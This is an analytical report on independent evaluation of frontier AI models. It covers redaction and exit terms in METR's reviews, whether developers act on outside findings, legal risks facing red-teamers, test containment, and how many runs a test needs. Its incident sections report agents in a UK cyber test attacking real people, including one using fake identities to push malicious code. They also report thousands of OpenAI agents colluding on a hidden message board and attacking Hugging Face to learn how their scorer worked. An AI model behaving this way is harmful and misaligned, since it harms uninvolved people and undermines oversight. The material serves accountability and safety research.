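- **Balance**: whether the company's legitimate interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing.
- **Materiality**: whether any removed passage bore on METR's disagreements with the company.

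Materiality is probably the most useful of these to an outsider, who mainly wants to know whether the redacted text would change the verdict. METR judged the redactions small and reasonable. Only one group was material, and it covered how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information, and Anthropic added a description to the public report.

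The review changed before publication. An earlier version listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version listed nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems in its report. METR printed both sets of numbers, so readers can at least see that the final version was milder than the draft.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and applied the same criteria to five redactions. Anthropic attributed four of them to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR accepted all five, but noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It also thought the company could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside.

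Redactions were a small part of what readers could not see. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR dropped or softened some of its criticisms in response. For example, Anthropic used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. METR first considered the evidence from the scan significantly inadequate, then downgraded this to a minor issue after learning more about the results and about a human review. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks.

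Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included such answers in its report. The four criteria apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed, so they don't cover anything it never wrote down. A developer could meet all four by leaving awkward facts out of the draft and mentioning them only in conversation.

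In May, METR (2026) published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to account for the expected changes, but still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

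METR was more critical still in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed little risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because safeguards or alignment training had proved reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

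METR published this review five days after the announcement of employee-like access, but Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to older terms. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The company made no redactions, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. That speaks well of Anthropic, because a company that wanted a flattering review would probably not have allowed this one to be published. The veto still mattered, because if Anthropic had used it, readers might never have learned that the review existed.

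### The November redactions

METR's first assessment with high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, appeared on 5 November 2026. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because AI systems that help to build their successors could improve faster than people can check them. The evaluators wrote that they had been free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers to move faster.

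METR used its right to disclose that material had been redacted. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and stated that the table or other notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they can't judge whether they would agree with METR's interpretation of it.

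The redaction right also seems broader than the one Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic had referred to narrow categories fixed in advance, while METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information in the assessment. The difference may be small in practice, because almost anything about how a developer does research could help a rival. Any redaction category based on competition has this weakness, since embarrassing facts about a company's research are often commercially valuable too.

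METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), showed that information can be lost between a private report and a public one. The evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI that had not reached a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied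 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers learned both facts only because an outsider had seen the private version and could write about it. This is the best evidence so far that the arrangement gives the public information it would not otherwise have, even with most of the supporting evidence removed.

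### The silent exit

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public facts METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on the industry.

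METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

METR acknowledged that each company could "exit silently" at any point before it approved the release of its own non-public information. A company could have read its private report, disliked it and left without the public knowing. Silent exits can also bias the public report. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave. The report would then describe serious problems at one company in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. All four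 developers named in METR's report stayed to the end, but a reader cannot tell whether a fifth had left.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted redactions only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the pilot. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

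An auditor of company accounts would be in trouble for admitting such compromises, but METR had stated that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Few organisations describe their own compromises so precisely. The admission also supports the view that dependence can affect an evaluator's work even when the evaluator is honest and receives no fee. METR had persuaded four rival companies to take part voluntarily, and it wanted them to take part again.

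If companies had not been able to leave silently, perhaps two would have joined instead of four. A good compromise would be to let companies leave at any time but publish the list of participants at the start. A company could still avoid the report, but people would ask why.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI also had control over the text of METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which noted that the company's communications and legal staff had required review and approval. Legal staff might reasonably check for trade secrets, but communications staff are there to protect the company's image. METR described the pilot's terms as a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required a company's approval.

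METR has since published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. In October 2026, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal agents and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's willingness to allow this counts in its favour, but a reader would still want to know the terms of each audit, because a developer that allows one critical report can block the next.

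### Whether companies act on outside findings

Publishing findings does little good if nobody responds to them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center released on 18 November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out whether developers respond. Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued against black-box access, and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

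Of these, the researchers counted 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. They found that 179 of the 211 met criteria for significant risk that they had set beforehand. For each one, they looked for a public response from the company that was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

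The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action.

A developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or without naming the person who found it, would count as not having responded, so the 86% figure does not show that companies ignored that share of the problems. Companies have ordinary reasons to fix weaknesses quietly, since announcing a fix means admitting a fault and may show attackers where to look. Some findings were only a few months old when the study appeared, so companies may not have had time to respond. The researchers also had to judge whether responses were in proportion to the risk, and others could disagree with their judgments.

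The result would be troubling even if companies had secretly dealt with half of the 154 findings. Of the 179, 77 (43%) would still lack an adequate response, and users and regulators would have no way to tell which problems had been dealt with.

The definition leaves out some effects of outside evaluation. Anthropic rewrote parts of its 2025 risk report after METR criticised it, and found a fourth security incident while preparing files for METR, but neither is a change to a model or a safeguard. Counting public mitigations may therefore understate METR's influence inside companies.

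Casper and his colleagues also compared evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures that would give evaluators access, require companies to respond and fix problems, and have someone verify the fixes and follow up. Most of this would need a regulator, but embedded evaluators could start verifying fixes without one because they can see whether a company has changed anything. For example, METR could begin each new review of Anthropic by listing its previous recommendations and what the company did about each.

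## Permission to attack a system, and responsibility when a test does harm

Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR permission to attack some of their systems. Most outside testers work without special permission, under the standard customer terms, which usually forbid what a tester needs to do. A developer can then welcome one tester's attack as useful research and close another tester's account for sending the same prompts.

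Developers have good reasons to control who attacks their models. In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability targeted real companies and people who had not agreed to take part. An auditor needs the freedom to make a system fail, but must keep the failure from affecting anyone outside the test.

### Terms of use and account bans

Usage policies typically prohibit customers from bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce hateful, false or dangerous material, both of which red-teamers do on purpose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that the leading developers' terms prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. The developers reserved the right to close an offender's account or to sue.

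A developer can close a researcher's account faster than it can sue, and without a judge's approval. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Midjourney repeatedly banned their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had reported that its image generator plagiarised other people's work. It gave him no warning or explanation. Such bans can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people returning. Only three of the seven companies examined appeared to have an appeals process.

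The fear of a ban can also distort research. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose milder attacks than they would like, wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, or share results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research. It leaves out researchers whom the terms scared off completely, so it can't show how much work the terms prevented.

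OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, according to the same paper. Loose enforcement helps researchers day to day, but it leaves many of them in breach of terms that the company could enforce at any time. An evaluator that uses the same account for all its other work has a lot to lose by annoying the company.

Testers avoid this problem with models they can download, because they can run them on their own computers without an account. This is one reason so much outside research in 2024 used Meta's Llama 2. But even Llama 2 had a licence that ended if somebody used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

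### Computer-access law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has, and victims can also sue. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms of use might count as a crime, but two court decisions have made that much less likely.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and employers, but the sites' terms banned false information. Two of them, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, also worked on the pymetrics audit. A federal judge in Washington concluded that breaking a public website's terms would not by itself violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had anything to fear from the Act.

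The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that this did not violate the CFAA, even though it broke his department's rules, because he was entitled to use the database. Under this reading, a person either has access or does not, whatever the purpose. An AI customer who sends forbidden prompts through a valid account is in a similar position.

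The Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized under the CFAA or only a technical barrier can. A tester who continues after being banned is probably at greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. If a developer bans a critic and sends a similar letter, further testing may therefore violate the CFAA as well as the contract.

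Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it defines this research as work on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a system for racial bias. Longpre and colleagues also point out that when OpenAI sought to dismiss a lawsuit by The New York Times, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

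Other countries are considering statutory protection. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, calculated in June that a proposed defence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. In July, Latvia opened a consultation on a law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure. According to *Policy Pulse*, the draft bases protection on a test's outcome, not the tester's intent. A careful AI tester could therefore lose protection if an agent did something the tester didn't intend.

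### The copyright ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. AI researchers worried that defeating a model's safeguards might count as bypassing such a lock. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office.

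In 2024 the Librarian refused an exemption for AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) had agreed that research into biased and harmful output was important, but concluded that section 1201 was not what stood in its way. It considered three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A password is a lock, and hacking a login system could break the law. But most district courts have held that using valid login details does not, even without authorisation. By the same reasoning, section 1201 does not stop a banned researcher from opening a new account.
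- **Usage limits.** These make users wait, and a researcher who slows down is complying with them.
- **Safeguards.** A nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through a model's filters, so the filters do not lock anyone out. The system also appears to process a prompt written to defeat its safeguards in the same way as any other prompt.

The supporters' own evidence weakened their argument. They cited a study that excluded Baidu's chatbot Ernie from its main experiment because repeated attacks led to account suspensions. The office accepted that bans had hindered this research but saw no sign that copyright law had. It also quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions. Southen's experience weakened the argument further, since he had opened two more accounts after being banned and finished the project.

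The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the reasoning "actually good news" because the office made clear that common methods of AI testing do not by themselves violate section 1201. That seems right, although the office based its view on a thin record and a court might disagree. The office also stressed that it was not approving of researchers who break a platform's terms, and a developer can still ban them.

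The U.S. Copyright Office is considering ten classes of new or expanded exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The office does not say in its summary whether any class covers AI research. It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. This should preserve the exemption for security research, which the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin asked the office to renew in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. Supporters of the failed AI exemption doubted that the security exemption would cover tests for bias.

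### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue people who test released models in good faith, which they call a legal safe harbour, and not to ban them, which they call a technical safe harbour. In return, testers would have to stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

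| Danger to the tester | What the developer would promise | What the tester would still face |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit from the developer | To treat the research as authorised and waive the terms that forbid it | A dispute over whether the tester followed the rules |
| A lawsuit from somebody else | To state publicly that the tester acted in good faith | The lawsuit |
| An account ban | To make reasonable efforts to avoid one, hear appeals and restore accounts | Lost time while the appeal goes on |
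| Criminal charges | Nothing that binds prosecutors | Prosecution, for example over illegal images the model produced |

The value of these promises depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for traditional security research but kept "sole discretion" over that decision. A tester who had embarrassed either company would have needed that same company to decide that the tester had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the company gives up this discretion.

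OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording still left some doubt about what it covered. Developers have also paid for attacks on terms they set. In its *Agent bio bug bounty call* (2025), OpenAI offered $25,000 for a prompt that would defeat the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. It chose the participants and required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Such a programme can improve a product, but it gives the public no independent account of what the testers found.

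*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses what should happen after somebody finds a flaw. It proposes a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce a problem and judge its urgency, and disclosure programmes that cover much more than security. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, because a prompt that defeats one model often works on others. If an outside body kept the dated reports, it could also show who had known about a flaw and for how long. Outsiders had no public response to consult for most of the serious findings that Casper and his colleagues collected.

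### Who decides who may test

The developer's best argument against a broad exemption is that its computers can't detect a tester's intentions. Suppose 200 researchers and 2,000 criminals are attacking the same model. If the developer exempts anyone who claims to be a researcher, and half the criminals make that claim, it will exempt 1,000 criminals along with the 200 researchers. If a reviewer instead checks the identity and plans of each of these applicants, wrongly approving 1% of the criminals and rejecting 10% of the researchers, the exemption will go to 10 criminals and 180 researchers.

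This is a strong case for screening, but somebody other than the developer could do it. A developer that runs its own access programme can choose its examiners. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programmes, and that unsuccessful applicants might hear nothing. An overloaded review team could explain both, even if nobody meant to exclude critics. Either way, the researchers admitted are likely to be closer to the company than other applicants.

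Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let universities and nonprofits approve researchers instead. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. But the developer could still choose only friendly partners, and a university that has to answer for misuse might turn down the riskiest tests, which may be the ones the public most needs. A developer unwilling to let others approve researchers could at least publish its criteria and let an independent panel hear appeals.

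Governments and developers have both restricted access to the models that are best at hacking. *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had joined Anthropic's Mythos 5 behind a US government access barrier. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In September, Google limited its Gemini Cyber model to vetted defenders, *Policy Pulse* reported. Defenders mainly want to secure their own software, so a programme for them may not admit people who want to examine the model itself. A safe harbour would not help those left out, because it protects testing without granting access to a model.

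It also would not protect a tester whose work harms somebody else, because a developer who permits attacks on its own model cannot give permission on behalf of a stranger whose computer the model attacks.

### The British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had far more permission than an ordinary tester. In July 2026 it compared two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks) by setting AI agents a hacking challenge on each. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The developers' filters against malicious hacking were off, and the agents could use the open internet so that the test would show what a capable attacker could do. Both settings had been common in such tests.

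Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

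Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate does not reliably predict how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and used what it left. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test itself, which might have detected the behaviour days earlier.

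AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Errors in some instructions had also led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But these errors do not fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

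AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind. By early August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews.

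### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The larger incident that month involved no outside auditor. OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

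Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given those tasks shared a reason to cheat, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway. Impossible tasks therefore played a part in both incidents, so checking that a test has a legitimate solution is a safety measure as well as good practice.

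The attack also affected OpenAI, which by late August had slowed its most advanced development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trained its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

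On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is likely to matter in other cases too, because hacking laws mostly deal with deliberate break-ins and fit poorly when an agent acts on its own. Negligence instead depends on whether somebody took reasonable care against a danger they should have expected. After July 2026, few evaluators could credibly claim not to have expected an agent to leave its test.

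### Who investigated the incidents

AISI investigated its own test, a form of self-review. It had an interest in blaming the model's behaviour, while Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test's settings. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely. The admissions each organisation made against its own interest deserve the most weight. AISI described mistakes in its test, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

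When AISI published its report, it planned to have METR carry out an independent review but had not settled the scope. METR would bring useful experience, but AISI helps fund it. A reviewer that receives no money from AISI or Anthropic would be better, though it might be hard to find one with the necessary skills.

METR has also investigated both developers. For the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and one person from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no fee but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could explain much of what the agents had done. They did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies or a later break-in by agents to OpenAI's infrastructure,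 so they could not judge whether OpenAI was fixing the right things.

OpenAI deserves credit for cooperating. It had planned a two-day visit, then twice invited METR back to fill gaps that METR had identified, and it supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders had affected its decisions on drafting and redactions. It had acknowledged the same influence on its earlier pilot with four developers.

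Anthropic's agreement with METR over Anthropic's own July incidents had broader terms. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), those incidents resulted from a configuration error in a third party's test environment. Anthropic would give METR eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period and access to employees, whom it would permit to share confidential information. Both sides had to agree to any extension, so Anthropic could refuse more time even if METR found something that needed it.

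According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish what an agent did and whether it deceived anyone, then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the proposed remedy would work. This could take weeks or months. A developer that can end the investigation after a few days can prevent outsiders from investigating its training.

When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash, the aircraft's manufacturer can supply engineers and propose conclusions, but the board decides the probable cause. A similar body for AI could use a company's expertise without giving it control, and could require records from both the developer and the tester. Without such a body, the company or institute with the most to lose from an investigation usually decides whether outsiders may investigate, and for how long.

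### Containing a test without handing over control

The auditor is responsible for containing its own test, and a contract with the developer does not remove that responsibility. A developer may fairly insist on proper containment before it supplies a dangerous model, but it should not get to approve each attack, because it could then block the ones most likely to succeed. The table shows one way to divide the work.

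| Task | The auditor | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the test away from other people's systems | Blocks every connection the test does not need | Agrees a minimum standard in advance, which an outside security firm checks |
| Watching the test | Monitors it live, with staff on duty who can end it | Reports signs of danger on its own servers |
| Stopping the test | Can stop it at any time | Can stop it only in emergencies defined in the contract, and gives written reasons |
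| Dealing with an incident | Warns the people affected and preserves the full record | Receives a copy but cannot alter it |

The emergency stop is the hardest part of the contract to agree on. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off whatever the contract says, and in a real emergency it should. But the contract can require the auditor to publish when each stop happened and the reason given, and let an outside expert examine the records afterwards. A developer that stopped a test just as its safeguards began to fail would then have to explain why.

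The auditor can't rely on instructions to stop a model from doing harm, and blocking its connection to the target is more reliable. AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately.

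However, containment makes a test less realistic, because the auditor can't see how a model in a sealed network would use the open internet. This is one reason AISI allowed internet access. An auditor can build copies of common websites inside the network and have consenting staff run the accounts the model might contact. This takes more work, and the copies will always miss something. But a more accurate score does not justify exposing the volunteer who maintains a software project to an attack, because that person never agreed to take part.

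Somebody also has to pay for the damage if containment fails. A large developer or a government could probably cover it, while a small evaluator might go bankrupt. If the developer promised to cover the evaluator's losses, that promise would be another benefit the developer could withdraw after a harsh report. Insurance paid for by a common fund would avoid this, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the containment.

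A developer may still respond to an incident by stopping all outside tests. In early September, *Policy Pulse* reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing. A short pause to repair containment is sensible, but the public loses outside scrutiny while it lasts. The developer should therefore publish the reason for the pause and the conditions for resuming. It should also apply the same restrictions to comparable tests by its own staff, since keeping outsiders away would not have protected Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test that OpenAI ran itself.

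## How many runs a test needs

An auditor who has permission to test a model and a safe place to do it must still run the model enough times to find rare failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 requests will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000, yet a popular service would repeat that failure thousands of times a day. The developer often determines how many runs the auditor gets through its prices, usage limits and release date, so it can limit what the auditor can find without editing the report.

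### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures wants to know how large *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

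*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* test runs without a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A test of 1,000 runs with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day for a service with a billion daily requests. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, and at exactly that rate the same service would fail 10,000 times a day. If one of the 300,000 runs fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 100,000. The auditor would need about 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 100,000.

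Sheahan and Carroll (2026), researchers at OpenAI, use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They tested models on about 100,000 conversations and noted that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but it takes thousands of clean runs to show that failures are rare. Whether a small test favors the developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it must prove it wrong. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, a test of 300 runs will find no failures 74% of the time. The developer therefore gains from a small test if the model passes unless the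 auditor catches a failure. If the developer must instead show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, 300 clean runs are too few, and the developer has a reason to allow 3,000. Because a small test can miss rare failures, an auditor should report the upper bound on the failure rate and not just write "no failures found".

### What the runs cost

The cost of a test depends mostly on how long each run lasts. Assume that a short chat question costs one cent, including grading. Agent tasks cost far more because the model may take dozens of steps. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. On PaperBench, a test in which an agent tries to reproduce a research paper, one attempt with an older OpenAI model cost about $400 before grading.

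| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Chat questions at $0.01 | Agent tasks at $1.84 | Research tasks at $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $552 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $5,520 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $552,000 | $120 million |

A university department could afford the whole column for chat questions. The last figure for research tasks is well above the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August. Customers start far fewer long agent tasks than chats, so a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean fewer failures a day. But one failure by an agent with access to a company's computers can do more damage than one bad answer from a chatbot.

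In practice, evaluators pay for far fewer runs than the table requires. The $40,000 spent on the leaderboard paid for one attempt at each task by each combination of model and software. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts would cost about $320,000. Repeating a test can change the verdict. On one customer-service test, an agent succeeded in 60% of single attempts but passed all eight attempts on only 25% of tasks.

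Researchers have found ways to shorten tests, but mainly for comparing models' abilities. With older question-and-answer tests, they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction was by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes another method, stopping a run once software can predict whether the agent will succeed. Both methods could cause an auditor to miss rare misbehaviour, because a shortened test may leave out the task that triggers it, and an agent may misbehave near the end of a run that looked predictable.

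Runs also take time to check. METR gives each model six attempts at each task in its main test of software skills, or about 1,000 runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these runs should take about a day in theory, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and staff have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

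### Real use and deliberate attack

The rule of three applies only to the population of requests the auditor sampled. If the auditor wants to know how often customers will meet a failure, it needs a random sample of what customers ask. An auditor that found no failures on 300,000 school mathematics questions would learn nothing from them about requests for medical advice. The rule also would not apply to AISI's test in July, because the runs influenced one another.

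Developers hold the best samples of real use, but usually cannot share them because the conversations are private. OpenAI has used its own to predict how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and their predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

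In their largest error for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would misuse its search tool as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last, although it did better where rates had changed substantially. A random sample of past conversations is therefore useful evidence about ordinary use, but an auditor should add a wide margin for error.

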